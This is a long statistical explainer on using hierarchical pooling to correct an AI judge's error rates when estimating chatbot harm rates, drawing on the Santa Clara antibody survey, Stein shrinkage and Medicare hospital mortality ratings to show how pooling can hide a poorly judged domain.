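The second version of the survey listed 13 studies of the test's specificity and three of its sensitivity. *Building up to a hierarchical model* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) reports that seven of the specificity studies had no false positives in 2,412 samples combined, while the other six had 16 in 912. If the test had the same false positive rate everywhere, about 0.5%, we would expect about 12 false positives in the first group and four in the second.

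Gelman and Carpenter report that the statistician Will Fithian analysed these data without Bayesian methods and showed that they are incompatible with a constant specificity. He also showed that once specificity can vary, the survey cannot rule out an infection rate of zero. This is because a false positive rate of 1.5% would produce about 50 positives among 3,330 uninfected people, and four of the 13 studies, all of them small, had a higher observed rate.

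Complete pooling would have hidden this. Combining the data from all 13 specificity studies, and separately from all three sensitivity studies, gives a corrected infection rate of about 1.2% (approximate 95% interval 0.7% to 1.8%). The interval excludes zero only because the calculation assumes that the Santa Clara test had exactly the average specificity.

In their hierarchical model, Gelman and Carpenter put a half-normal hyperprior on each spread. A half-normal(0, s) distribution is the positive half of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. It favours spreads near zero and makes spreads above 2s unlikely. They tried two values of s. The table shows medians with 95% intervals, and the error rates are those of the test as used in the survey:

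| Hyperprior on both spreads | Infection rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal(0, 1) | 1.6% (0 to 16%) | 80% (7% to 100%) | 99.7% (98.7% to 100%) |
| Half-normal(0, 0.3) | 1.6% (0.1% to 2.1%) | 82% (62% to 96%) | 99.5% (98.7% to 99.9%) |

The upper limit of 16% infected, when only 1.5% tested positive, comes from the draws in which sensitivity varies very widely between studies. For 16% to have been infected, the test would have to detect fewer than one infection in ten, whereas the three sensitivity studies found 92%, 73% and 71%. But three studies provide very little information about how much sensitivity varies. Under the weaker hyperprior, the 95% interval for the spread of sensitivity on the logit scale ran from 0.11 to 2.16. The chance that a new study has a sensitivity below 10% is less than one in 100,000 if the spread is at its median of 0.87, but about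 4% if it is 2.16.

As found earlier, small changes around a sensitivity of about 0.8 hardly affect the corrected rate when harm is rare. But the correction divides by Se + Sp − 1, so when sensitivity might be as low as 0.1, the divisor might also be close to 0.1, and the corrected rate can be many times larger.

With the stronger hyperprior, the sensitivity of a new study would typically fall between 0.78 and 0.87, which Gelman and Carpenter considered reasonable. They then repeated the analysis with many combinations of hyperprior scales for sensitivity and specificity. The median infection rate hardly changed, but the upper limit of its interval became almost unconstrained as the sensitivity scale approached 1, so they concluded that this scale had to be 0.5 or less. The specificity scale could safely be large because 13 studies provided enough information about specificity. Scales close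 to zero force complete pooling, which made the intervals too narrow.

Gelman and Vehtari ran a different check, which gives the prior slightly more or less weight and measures how far the results move. With the half-normal(0, 1) hyperpriors, it flagged both the infection rate and the survey's sensitivity as depending heavily on the prior. Their code varies only the priors on the means of the two pools, not the hyperpriors on the spreads. With three studies, even the estimated mean of the sensitivity pool depends partly on its prior.

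### The same choice for an AI judge

In the sparse cell from the previous section, with its 38 harmless and two harmful labels, the pool strength for specificity was 100. Other values give very different results, with everything else unchanged:

| Specificity pool strength | Standard deviation of specificity across cells | Pool weight | Estimated specificity | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
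| 10 | 5.1 points | 21% | 93.1% | −1.2% |
| 100 | 1.7 points | 72% | 95.7% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 points | 96% | 96.8% | 3.6% |

A joint fit would not return the negative value, but it would still need a pool strength. The strength of the sensitivity pool matters much less here. Lowering it from 20 to 2 raises the corrected rate from 2.1% to 2.6%, and increasing it to 200 leaves the rate at 2.1%.

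This sparse cell is more sensitive to the hyperprior than the Santa Clara survey in one respect, because its estimate moves as well as its interval. The cell's own labels imply a specificity of 92%, while the pool's mean is 97%, and the pool strength determines how much weight each gets. In Santa Clara, the hyperprior changed the interval but left the median at 1.6%, because the survey had no validation samples of its own and its error rates stayed near the centre of their pools whatever the spread.

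A developer therefore can't simply copy a hyperprior from the antibody study. The specificity and sensitivity pools used in the examples both have a spread of about 0.65 on the logit scale. The three scales below differ greatly in how plausible they make such a spread:

| Hyperprior | Two thirds of sensitivities, if the spread equals the scale and 0.85 is typical | Prior chance of a spread above 0.65 |
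|---|---|---|
| Half-normal(0, 0.3) | 0.81 to 0.88 | 3% |
| Half-normal(0, 0.5) | 0.77 to 0.90 | 19% |
| Half-normal(0, 1) | 0.68 to 0.94 | 52% |

A scale of 0.3 made sense for a laboratory test that different sites ran on similar blood samples, but it is harder to defend for an AI judge. The miss rates from Timm and colleagues suggest a spread of about 0.3, while the four catch rates given earlier for the classifier in *HazardAuditor* have a spread of about 1.7. The classifier's rates are for requests, not outputs, so the comparison is rough, but a half-normal(0, 0.3) hyperprior would give almost no probability to a spread that large. Scales of 0.5 and 1 give it more probability but produce wider intervals.

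### When the estimated spread is zero

The opposite failure, complete pooling when the developer asked for partial pooling, is harder to notice. It can happen when the observed error rates differ by no more than binomial noise would predict. Subtracting the noise then leaves no variation, so software that reports a single best-fitting value sets the spread to exactly zero. The pool strength becomes infinite, and every cell receives the same sensitivity or specificity.

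The estimated spread is often zero even when the cells differ. Suppose the true sensitivities follow the pool used in the examples, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. With ten harmful labels in each of the twelve cells, binomial noise has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the estimated spread will be zero roughly a quarter of the time. With two harmful labels per cell, it will be zero about half the time, and a random sample of 40 usually provides even fewer than two when harm is rare.

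Gelman (2011) explains that a variance estimate of zero typically means that the data contain little information about the variance, not that the true variance is close to zero. Such an estimate is dangerous because it makes the output look more precise. If the spread of specificity were estimated as zero in the grid, the roughly 470 harmless labels would all count towards one shared value with a standard error of 0.8 points, compared with an uncertainty of 1.7 points in the sparse cell with partial pooling.

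One remedy is to put a hyperprior on the spread and average the results over its plausible values, as Gelman and Carpenter did. A half-normal hyperprior is highest at zero, so the most probable spread may still be zero. But the average also includes larger spreads, so the cells keep separate estimates and wider intervals.

The other remedy suits developers who want to keep using standard software that finds a single best estimate. Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, add a penalty that rules out zero. In its default form, the program maximises

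log-likelihood(σ) + log σ

instead of the log-likelihood alone. The second term falls without limit as σ approaches zero, so the estimate is always positive. To see how large it will be, suppose the log-likelihood is highest at zero and falls away as −σ²/(2s²), where s acts as the standard error. Setting the slope of the sum to zero gives 1/σ = σ/s², so σ = s. The estimate is one standard error above zero, which the data can't rule out. With more groups, s shrinks and the penalty stops mattering. Chung and colleagues found that their method gave better estimates and standard errors than maximum likelihood.

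Medical statisticians face related problems when they combine only a few studies. Felsch, Beckmann and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches*, which compares treatments rather than test accuracy, note that standard methods behave poorly with only two to four studies. They also note that one beta-binomial model, which combines binomial counts with a beta pool, has done well when data are sparse. For diagnostic tests, Takwoingi and colleagues warn that hierarchical models may fail to converge when some studies report a sensitivity or specificity of 100%. A cell where the judge caught the only harmful output is an extreme example, since its observed sensitivity is 100%.

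### Does the prior decide the answer?

Critics can reasonably object that such an analysis only returns the analyst's own assumptions. In the Santa Clara study, changing one assumed value from 1 to 0.3 cut the upper limit of the infection rate from 16% to 2.1%, and the study had no data that could show which value was right.

Gelman and Carpenter reply that every method makes a choice of this kind, whether or not it has a prior. In their second version, Bendavid and colleagues combined all the validation studies into one specificity and one sensitivity. That sets both spreads to zero, a much stronger assumption than a half-normal(0, 0.3) hyperprior. An analyst could instead estimate the spreads from the validation studies, but treating those estimates as exact ignores their uncertainty. Accounting for that uncertainty with only three sensitivity studies would again require an outside limit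 on how much sensitivity can vary.

Toulis (2020), in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, supports this reply by showing what a method without priors has to assume. The method checks every combination of infection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, and keeps those under which the observed counts are not too improbable. For the Californian data, this gave infection rates of 0 to 2%, close to Gelman and Carpenter's narrower interval. But Toulis assumed that the test's error rates were the same in the validation study and the survey. He concedes that this "may be untenable in practice", although he argues that the procedure doesn't strictly need it. His range narrows to 0.7 to 1.5% if the false positive rate was near 0.5%, but that is another assumption about specificity.

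The reply shows that dropping the prior doesn't remove the assumption, but it doesn't show that 0.3 was the right value. Gelman and Carpenter chose 0.3 after the weaker hyperprior produced sensitivities they did not believe. They defend this as normal model building, in which analysts who see an implausible result realize that the model left out something they knew. Their knowledge here was fairly solid, because a test that caught at least 71% of infections in three studies is unlikely to have missed 90% of them in a fourth.

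A developer who tests its own chatbot is in a weaker position to choose a hyperprior. It can't dismiss a low sensitivity as absurd, because AI judges have missed more than half of the harmful material in some categories. It also has an interest in the result, and could try several hyperpriors until the harm rate looks acceptable. Choosing the hyperprior before calculating any corrected harm rates would prevent this. Publishing the rates under weaker and stronger pooling, as in the table for the sparse cell, would let readers see how much the harm rate depends on the choice.

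If a decision would change between the top and bottom of that range, the developer needs more labels from that cell. If the cell had 400 harmless labels instead of 38, and the judge flagged 17 of them, the three pool strengths would give estimates of 2.3%, 2.6% and 3.4%.

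## When does pooling hide a domain that the judge handles badly?

If the judge is much worse in one domain than in the others, and experts have labelled few of that domain's outputs, a hierarchical model will estimate the judge's error rates there as close to the pool's mean. The domain's corrected harm rate will then be too low if the judge has low sensitivity there, and too high if it has low specificity.

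To keep the arithmetic short, the two examples below treat a whole domain as one cell of 10,000 outputs. The pools are again Beta(17, 3) for sensitivity and Beta(97, 3) for specificity.

### A domain where the judge misses most of the harm

Suppose 5% of the outputs on financial questions are harmful. The judge's specificity there is 0.97, as in a typical cell, but its sensitivity is only 0.40. It flags 200 of the 500 harmful outputs and 285 of the 9,500 harmless ones, a flag rate of 4.85%. Suppose also that the developer knows the specificity exactly, so that only the sensitivity is in doubt. The corrected harm rate then depends on how many of the domain's harmful outputs experts have labelled:

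| Harmful outputs labelled | Random labels needed to find them | Pool weight | Estimated sensitivity | Corrected harm rate (truth: 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.85 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100 | 80% | 0.76 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 400 | 50% | 0.63 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 17% | 0.48 | 4.2% |

Each row assumes that the judge flagged exactly 40% of the labelled harmful outputs. With no labelled harmful outputs, the corrected estimate is about 226 harmful outputs instead of 500. The corrected rate is (0.40 − 0.03) / (0.85 − 0.03), or 45%, of the true rate, whatever the true rate is. If a fifth of the outputs were harmful, the developer would report 9%.

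With no harmful labels, the interval is too narrow to reveal the problem. It runs from roughly 1.6% to 3.0% and excludes the true rate. It is this narrow because, under the pool, the chance of a sensitivity of 0.40 or lower is only about one in 90,000. Yet real judges do perform that badly on some material. The seven classifiers that Yang and colleagues tested caught between 23% and 64% of the harmful responses to rewritten prompts.

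Labeling 100 harmful outputs would remove most of the error, but at a 5% harm rate experts would have to read about 2,000 random outputs to find that many. The developer would then hardly need the judge, because the share of harmful outputs among those 2,000 gives the harm rate with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. A joint fit also uses the number of harmful outputs among the random labels, but this changes the estimate little when there are few labels. With five harmful outputs among 100 random labels, the joint estimate is about 2.8%, compared with 2.5% in the table.

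### Why the flags cannot reveal low sensitivity

When the specificity is known to be 0.97, the Rogan–Gladen equation for this domain reduces to

π × (Se − 0.03) = 0.0185

Any pair of values that satisfies this equation fits the flags equally well:

| Sensitivity | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2.3% |
| 0.60 | 3.2% |
| 0.40 | 5.0% |
| 0.20 | 10.9% |

A judge that catches most of a small amount of harm can produce the same flag rate as a judge that misses most of a larger amount. Running the judge on a million outputs would measure the 0.0185 more precisely but would not show which row is correct. Because sensitivity can't exceed 1, the flags imply a harm rate of at least 1.9%, but they set no useful maximum. The pool therefore determines the row, which is near the top of the table.

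Only harmful outputs from the domain itself can separate the rows, and experts have to find them without relying on the judge's flags.

### A domain with too many false alarms

Suppose that in medical questions the judge's sensitivity is the usual 0.85, but its specificity is 0.90 and only 1% of the outputs are harmful. Out of 10,000 outputs, it flags 85 of the 100 harmful ones and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones, a flag rate of 10.75%. Correcting that rate with the pool means gives an estimated harm rate of 9.5%, more than nine times the true rate.

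Here too, the estimates improve slowly as experts label more outputs from the domain. If experts label 40 outputs as harmless and the judge flagged four of them, the specificity estimate falls from 97% to 95% and the corrected rate falls from 9.5% to 7.2%. If they label 400 as harmless and the judge flagged 40 of them, the corrected rate falls to 2.8%.

Fixing this error takes much less expert labeling than fixing the one in financial questions, because experts need to read only about 404 outputs to find 400 harmless ones. The same labels are also evidence that the estimated harm rate is too high. At a harm rate of 7.2%, 40 random outputs would contain about three harmful ones, but in this domain experts will probably find none. A joint fit that takes this into account estimates the harm rate at about 5%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.4% to 9.5%. The estimate is still far too high, but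 the interval includes the true rate.

People are more likely to notice when poor specificity inflates the reported harm rate than when poor sensitivity lowers it. A reported rate of 7% would prompt someone to read the flagged outputs and find that 92% of the flags were false alarms, whereas nobody would have a reason to check the outputs behind a reported rate of 2.3%.

### Lower total error, higher error for the outlier

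Statisticians accept errors like these because pooling reduces the total error across all the cells. Efron and Morris, in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (1975), describe the classic result, which James and Stein published in 1961. Suppose we have k separate estimates, each with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 1. Without pooling, the expected total of their squared errors is k. James and Stein's method starts from a guess μᵢ for each true value θᵢ and pulls every estimate towards its guess. The pull is weaker when the estimates lie far from the guesses overall. Efron and Morris show that the expected total is then at most

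k − (k − 2)² / (k − 2 + Σ(θᵢ − μᵢ)²)

With three or more estimates, this is below k however bad the guesses are. If every guess is right, it is 2.

The guarantee covers the total and says nothing about any single estimate. Take twelve cells and suppose that the guess is exactly right for eleven of them. The expected squared errors depend on how far the twelfth cell's true value is from its guess:

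| Twelfth cell's distance from the guess | Its squared error | Squared error of each other cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.17 | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| 5 standard errors | 3.2 | 0.53 | 9.0 |
| 10 standard errors | 2.0 | 0.83 | 11.1 |
| Any distance, no pooling | 1 | 1 | 12 |

When the outlying cell is five standard errors away, pooling more than triples that cell's squared error but lowers the total across all twelve cells by a quarter. At ten standard errors, the estimates are so scattered that the method barely pools them. The outlier's error is smaller than at five, but the other eleven cells lose most of the benefit.

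Hierarchical models behave in the same way, because a badly judged outlier widens the estimated spread between cells. The model then pools less, which makes the estimates for all the other cells less precise. Suppose the developer knew the sensitivity of eleven cells exactly, and these sensitivities varied as in the pool with κ = 20. Adding a twelfth cell with a known sensitivity of 0.40 would reduce the pool strength κ to about 6. In an ordinary cell with ten harmful labels, the pool weight would drop from 67% to 38%.

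Pooling hides a badly judged domain most completely when the domain has very few harmful labels. With only two, a low observed sensitivity could easily be due to chance, so the estimated spread between domains stays small and the domain's estimate comes almost entirely from the pooled average. The domain weakens the pooling only if it has enough harmful labels to make chance an unlikely explanation.

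For a judge, the size of the trade-off depends on the label count. Suppose the true sensitivity is 0.85 in eleven cells and 0.40 in the twelfth, and the pool is fixed at Beta(17, 3). The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of the sensitivity estimate in percentage points:

| Harmful labels per cell | Ordinary cell, no pooling | Ordinary cell, pooled | Outlier, no pooling | Outlier, pooled |
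|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 2 | 35 | 41 |
| 20 | 8 | 4 | 11 | 23 |

With two labels per cell, pooling makes the estimates far better in the ordinary cells and only slightly worse in the outlier, where two labels give a poor estimate anyway. With 20 labels per cell, pooling halves the error in the ordinary cells and doubles it in the outlier. Without pooling, the outlier's estimate is about as likely to be too low as too high, but pooling makes it nearly always too high, so the estimated harm rate is nearly always too low.

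In a 1971 paper, Efron and Morris noted that the usual Bayesian estimate has a high expected error when the true value is far from the prior's mean, and they proposed compromises between the pooled and unpooled estimates. In 2019, Efron distinguished analysts who want one overall measure of accuracy for a whole set of estimates from those who want to draw conclusions about individual ones. A developer who reports the average harm rate across a grid mostly needs overall accuracy. But a developer who must decide whether the chatbot can answer financial questions needs an accurate estimate for that domain, and if the domain is an outlier, its pooled estimate can be badly wrong even when the total error is low.

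James and Stein's guarantee also requires normally distributed estimates with equal standard errors. A grid of judge error rates doesn't meet these conditions, because the observed sensitivities are proportions and the cells have different numbers of labels.

### Intervals that are right on average

A hierarchical model's 95% intervals have a similar weakness. If the pool is right, they contain the true value 95% of the time on average over cells drawn from the pool. Coverage, the share of samples in which the interval contains the true value, can be much lower in a particular cell. With 20 harmful labels and the pool Beta(17, 3), coverage is more than 99% for a cell with a true sensitivity of 0.85 but about 13% for the domain with a sensitivity of 0.40. Coverage for that domain is zero with five harmful labels and about 62% with 100.

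In a stricter test on hospital data, Morris (2012) requires adequate coverage for each hospital separately and for every possible setting of the pool's parameters. Even this test averages over the values that a hospital's true rate could take under the model, so a hospital whose true rate is far in the tail can still get intervals that nearly always miss it.

In *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) report coverage for an AI evaluation of this kind. For 298 pairs of language models on the comparison site LM Arena, they estimated how often people preferred one model's answers to the other's. An automated scorer predicted the preferences, and the researchers used a sample of human votes to correct its bias in each pair. Their method pools the scorer's biases across pairs, much as a hierarchical model pools a judge's error rates.

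The intervals were supposed to miss the true value 10% of the time, but those based on the uncorrected scorer missed it 65% of the time. Pooled intervals that assumed normally distributed biases missed it 11% of the time and were about a quarter narrower than intervals from the human votes alone. That 11% is an average over 298 pairs, and it would be the same if the intervals for 19 pairs always missed and those for the other 279 missed 5% of the time.

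A more flexible version of the method, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, missed 15% of the time. Ling and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the scorer's bias may be related to how precisely each pair's bias can be estimated. The method assumes that the two are unrelated. Such a relationship is especially harmful because pooling changes the least precise estimates most.

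Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) warn in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks* that averaging a judge's corrections across tasks produces a biased shared correction if the gap between the judge's verdicts and human labels differs even mildly between tasks.

### Small hospitals in the United States

The closest documented case of pooling hiding bad cells comes from medicine. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, used to run a website called Hospital Compare that reported each hospital's death rate within 30 days of a heart attack. Small hospitals treat so few heart attacks that their raw rates vary a lot from year to year, so Medicare used a hierarchical model that adjusted for how ill the patients were and pulled each hospital's result towards the national average, most strongly where there were few patients. Each hospital corresponds to a cell, and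 its patients correspond to the labels in that cell.

The model treated hospital size as irrelevant to quality, although earlier research had generally found higher death rates at hospitals with fewer patients. Ross, Normand and Wang (2010) found this pattern for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia in more than three million hospital stays. The hospitals with few patients, which the model pulled hardest towards the average, were therefore the most likely to be worse than average.

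Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *The Hospital Compare mortality model and the volume-outcome relationship*, tested the Hospital Compare model on 208,157 heart attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. The model significantly underestimated death rates at small hospitals, and its predictions improved when they added the number of patients each hospital treated.

George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, checked the model on patients it had not seen. They fitted it to two years of data and predicted deaths in the following six months. Their test covered the fifth of hospitals with the fewest heart attack patients, none of which had treated more than 23 in three years. These 747 hospitals had 1,302 patients in the test period. George and colleagues matched each of them to five similar patients at the busiest fifth of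 hospitals:

| | Deaths at small hospitals | Deaths among similar patients at large hospitals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% | 8.5 points |
| Predicted with one national pool | 23.1% | 21.6% | 1.5 points |
| Predicted when patient numbers are included | 28.4% | 20.7% | 7.7 points |

Medicare's model missed most of the extra risk at small hospitals. This is visible only when data from the small hospitals are combined, because a handful of patients at one hospital is compatible with almost any death rate. George and colleagues conclude that shrinkage can be very harmful when it pulls estimates towards the wrong target, and that Stein's result does not guarantee that it is safe in general.

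A low number of harmful labels could be a warning sign for an AI judge, as a low number of patients was for hospitals. With random sampling, a domain has few harmful labels because it has little harm or because experts read few of its outputs, and neither necessarily means that the judge is bad at it. But if experts find harmful outputs by reading what the judge flagged, a low count partly reflects low sensitivity. In the financial example, they would find at most 200 harmful outputs, compared with 425 if the judge's sensitivity were 0.85. Domains where experts are scarce may also be ones where the judge had less relevant training text, though this is a guess. In either case, the model would pull its estimates for the worst domains most strongly toward the average, as it did with small hospitals.

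### The statisticians' reply

After Medicare asked for an outside opinion, a committee of statisticians answered the criticism in *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012). The committee defended pooling with the example of a hospital that admits two heart attack patients. The hospital's observed death rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, but the national rate is about 16% and a hospital's true rate is very unlikely to be outside 5% to 25%. Publishing any of the three observed rates would mislead patients more than a number near the average would.

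The committee agreed that Medicare should consider pulling hospitals' estimates towards different targets depending on the hospitals' characteristics, and made evaluating this a top priority. It was more cautious about using the number of patients. Some small hospitals perform well, and a model that pulled their estimates towards a poor average for small hospitals would treat them unfairly. A hospital can also have few patients because its quality is poor and patients and doctors avoid it. Small hospitals might also look worse partly because the model adjusts less well for how ill their patients are. The committee neither endorsed nor rejected using patient numbers and asked for more study.

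The concern about unfairness also applies to AI judges. A developer who assumed the judge is poor in every domain with few labels would overstate the harm in the domains where it works well.

A later test suggests that the damage is concentrated among the smallest hospitals. Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2020), in *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings*, studied 115,084 patients who had a heart valve replaced at 1,166 hospitals. They compared Medicare's method with one that pulls each hospital towards others with similar patient numbers, and converted both sets of results into ratings of one to five stars:

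| Patients per hospital | Observed deaths relative to expected | Median estimate, Medicare's method | Hospitals whose star rating differed between methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 | 1.90 | 1.02 | 29.1% |
| 25 to 49 | 1.37 | 0.98 | 8.5% |
| 50 to 124 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 10.4% |

Patients at the smallest hospitals died almost twice as often as expected, but Medicare's method made the typical small hospital look average. It gave 93 of these hospitals three stars. The alternative method gave 43 of those 93 two stars and 13 one star. Glance and colleagues conclude that Medicare's method doesn't distort the ratings of hospitals with at least 25 cases, the minimum for public reporting.

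That conclusion holds for the star ratings but not for the death rates behind them. Hospitals with 25 to 49 patients had 37% more deaths than expected, but the typical estimate put them slightly below the expected number. Coarse ratings can agree even when one method substantially understates the risk, so a developer who needs an actual harm rate can't rely on that agreement.

### False outliers without pooling

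The strongest reason to keep pooling is that, without it, small samples make some well-judged cells look bad. In the twelve-cell grid, the judge's sensitivity is 0.85 in eleven cells and 0.40 in the twelfth. If experts label 40 random outputs per cell and the harm rate is 5%, each cell has two harmful outputs on average. In a well-judged cell with two harmful outputs, there is a 28% chance that the judge missed at least one, which makes its observed sensitivity 50% or lower. About three of the eleven good cells would therefore look bad by chance. The bad cell has an 84% chance of looking equally poor, so a developer who investigated every suspicious cell would usually find it, but would have about four cells to investigate.

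False outliers also distort the harm rates. Consider a cell that the judge handles well, with a known specificity and a true harm rate of 5%. If the judge caught only one of the cell's two labelled harmful outputs, the corrected rate would be 8.7%. If it caught neither, the corrected rate would be negative. A developer might then work for weeks on a chatbot's answers in domains that are no worse than the others, or mistake chance variation between two versions for an improvement.

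More labels make it easier to find real outliers without flagging false ones. *Quality of Quality Measurement* (Glance, Li and Dick, 2016) simulated hospital and doctor ratings and found that models with and without pooling were highly accurate at detecting very low-quality hospitals with very many patients. The share of poor performers that the models identified, and the share of their alarms that were false, varied widely with the model, the hospital's quality and its number of patients.

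In the grid with two harmful labels per cell, pooling puts every sensitivity estimate between 0.77 and 0.86. This removes the three false outliers, but it also hides the domain where the judge misses 60% of the harm.

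## How can expert labels reveal a badly judged domain?

A hierarchical model predicts how often the judge should catch harmful outputs in each cell. The developer can compare this prediction with the expert labels before relying on the pooled estimate. Statisticians call this comparison a predictive check.

Suppose experts have found five harmful outputs in each of the twelve cells. At a harm rate of 5%, this takes about 100 random labels per cell. Under the pool Beta(17, 3), the number that the judge catches varies because cells differ in sensitivity and because five outputs is a small sample. The chance that it catches k of the five in an ordinary cell allows for both:

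P(k) = C(5, k) × B(17 + k, 8 − k) / B(17, 3)

Here C(5, k) is the number of ways to pick k outputs from five, and B is the beta function. Adding the results for k = 0, 1 and 2 gives 4%, so the judge should rarely catch two or fewer in an ordinary cell. In the financial domain, where its sensitivity is 0.40, it does so 68% of the time. The developer can choose a stricter or more lenient cutoff:

| Investigate a cell if the judge caught | Chance for one ordinary cell | Chance of a false alarm among twelve ordinary cells | Chance of detecting the bad domain |
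|---|---|---|---|
| None of 5 | 0.05% | 0.6% | 8% |
| 1 or fewer | 0.6% | 8% | 34% |
| 2 or fewer | 4% | 41% | 68% |
| 3 or fewer | 18% | 91% | 91% |

No cutoff works well with five harmful labels. A developer who wants false alarms in fewer than 5% of evaluations can investigate only cells where the judge caught nothing, and will nearly always miss the bad domain. With a cutoff of two, the check raises a false alarm in 41% of evaluations that have no bad domain, and still misses a bad one about a third of the time.

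However, a false alarm means labelling more outputs in one cell, while a miss leaves the financial domain with a reported harm rate of about half the true one. If each investigation takes 300 more labels, a cutoff of two wastes about 150 labels per evaluation on ordinary cells, and a cutoff of three wastes about 650. The cutoff of three raises the chance of finding the bad domain from 68% to 91%, which seems worth the extra 500 labels if the developer is deciding whether the chatbot can answer financial questions.

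More labels lower both error rates. With 20 harmful labels per cell, the judge catches 12 or fewer in 4% of ordinary cells and 98% of cells in the bad domain. But getting 20 harmful labels means labeling about 400 randomly chosen items. A cell with only two harmful labels can hardly be checked, because even a judge with a sensitivity of 0.40 would catch at least one of them 64% of the time.

Low specificity is easier to detect. If experts label 100 harmless outputs per cell, the judge will have flagged eight or more of them in about 5% of ordinary cells, compared with 79% of cells in a domain with a specificity of 0.90.

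### Refitting without the cell

These calculations treat the pool as known. In practice, the developer estimates it from the labels, including those from the cell under test. A badly judged cell widens the estimated pool, which makes its own result look less surprising. Many standard checks reuse the cell's labels even more directly, by predicting them from the cell's final estimate, which those labels have already pulled down.

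Suppose the judge caught 8 of 20 harmful outputs in the financial domain, and that the labels in the other eleven cells are plentiful. The chance of a result this low depends heavily on which labels the prediction uses:

| Basis of the prediction | Chance of catching 8 or fewer of 20 |
|---|---|
| Pool fitted to the other eleven cells | 0.15% |
| Pool fitted to all twelve cells | 3% |
| The cell's own estimate, from the twelve-cell pool and its 20 labels | About 30% |

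The first calculation gives clear evidence of a problem, but the last gives none. The remedy is to refit the model without the cell, predict the cell's counts from the resulting pool, and repeat for every cell.

Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, found the same effect in real data that closely resemble the twelve-cell grid. They fitted a binomial model with a beta pool to deaths after open-heart surgery on babies at 12 English hospitals. Bristol had a much higher death rate than the other hospitals. Under the standard check, the fitted model had a 23% chance of producing a highest death rate at least as extreme as Bristol's, so the check did not flag a problem.

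They also tried a check that Marshall and Spiegelhalter proposed in 2003. It draws one death rate for a hospital from a model fitted to the other hospitals and another from the hospital's own data, then records how often the first is at least as high as the second. The share was 0.00 to two decimal places for Bristol, and the next lowest was 0.17.

A model check can have little power when there are few groups, even if it avoids using the data twice. Bayarri and Castellanos simulated groups whose true means came from skewed distributions, while the model assumed a normal one. With five groups, the standard check essentially never gave a p-value of 0.2 or lower. Their preferred check, which removes the information in the test statistic before fitting the model, gave a p-value of 0.05 or lower in 8% to 22% of simulations with five groups and 20% to 42% with ten.

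Statisticians disagree about how much the standard check's behaviour matters. *Estimating Cross-validatory Predictive P-values with Integrated Importance Sampling for Disease Mapping Models* (2016) argues that because its p-values cluster around 0.5 even when the model is right, they don't have their usual meaning. Gelman (2007) argues in *Comment* that a p-value only has to be a valid probability that new data from the model would be more extreme than the observed data, but he also thinks checks that leave data out are a good idea. A developer who investigates every cell below a cutoff needs to know how often ordinary cells will fall below it, and the leave-one-out version is clearly better for that.

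Another response to the paper, *Comment* (2008), lists the disadvantages of leaving groups out, including extra computation and the problem of running many tests at once. Refitting a twelve-cell model twelve times takes little computation. For grids with hundreds of cells, importance sampling can approximate the refits by reweighting the draws from a single fit.

Leaving out one cell at a time can still miss the problem if the judge handles a whole domain badly. The medical domain has four cells, one for each harm category, so removing one would still leave three badly judged cells in the pool. The developer should remove all four together. But that leaves only two of the three domains for estimating how much domains normally differ, so how surprising the medical domain looks depends largely on the hyperprior.

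### The masking test

A masking test checks whether pooling works for this judge at all, whereas a predictive check tests only one cell. The developer hides most of the labels in cells that have many, estimates those cells' error rates from the remaining labels and the pool, and compares the estimates with the rates calculated from all the labels.

The five harm domains that Timm and colleagues tested have enough labels for a small version. In the table, the pool for each domain has the combined miss rate of the other four as its mean and a strength of 20. The last two columns give the typical error, in percentage points, when all but five of the domain's harmful labels are hidden at random:

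| Domain | Miss rate from all its labels | Miss rate in the other four | Typical error, five labels alone | Typical error, five labels and the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 33.3% | 20.4% | 20 | 11 |
| Chemical | 19.0% | 24.5% | 17 | 6 |
| Cyber | 11.4% | 26.2% | 14 | 12 |
| Explosives | 26.9% | 22.7% | 19 | 5 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 22.9% | 23.7% | 18 | 4 |

With five labels per domain, pooling helps in every domain, including the two most unusual ones. If the developer keeps 20 labels per domain, pooling raises the typical error in cyber from about 5 points to about 8.

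Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) ran masking tests on a much larger scale in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. They estimated language models' accuracy on questions about different topics, using datasets with between 40 and more than 200 subgroups each. They drew small samples 1,000 times, some with as few as 10 questions from a subgroup, and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the full data. On multiple-choice questions, partially pooled estimates had about 30% lower mean squared error than the subgroups' own averages, and their intervals were about 20% narrower. On one set of text-generation tasks, however, pooling raised the mean squared error by 60%.

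These figures describe the models' accuracy, not a judge's error rates. They are also averages over subgroups, so the estimate for an outlier can be less accurate than the average. A developer should therefore publish the error for each masked cell and pay most attention to the largest.

Masking can also expose a badly built model. *Model-based metrics* (2021) compared estimates from 5,000 observations with the values from all 96,229 and found that overly simple models could be less accurate than the direct estimates, even for some larger subgroups. The models' poor predictions of held-out data signaled the problem.

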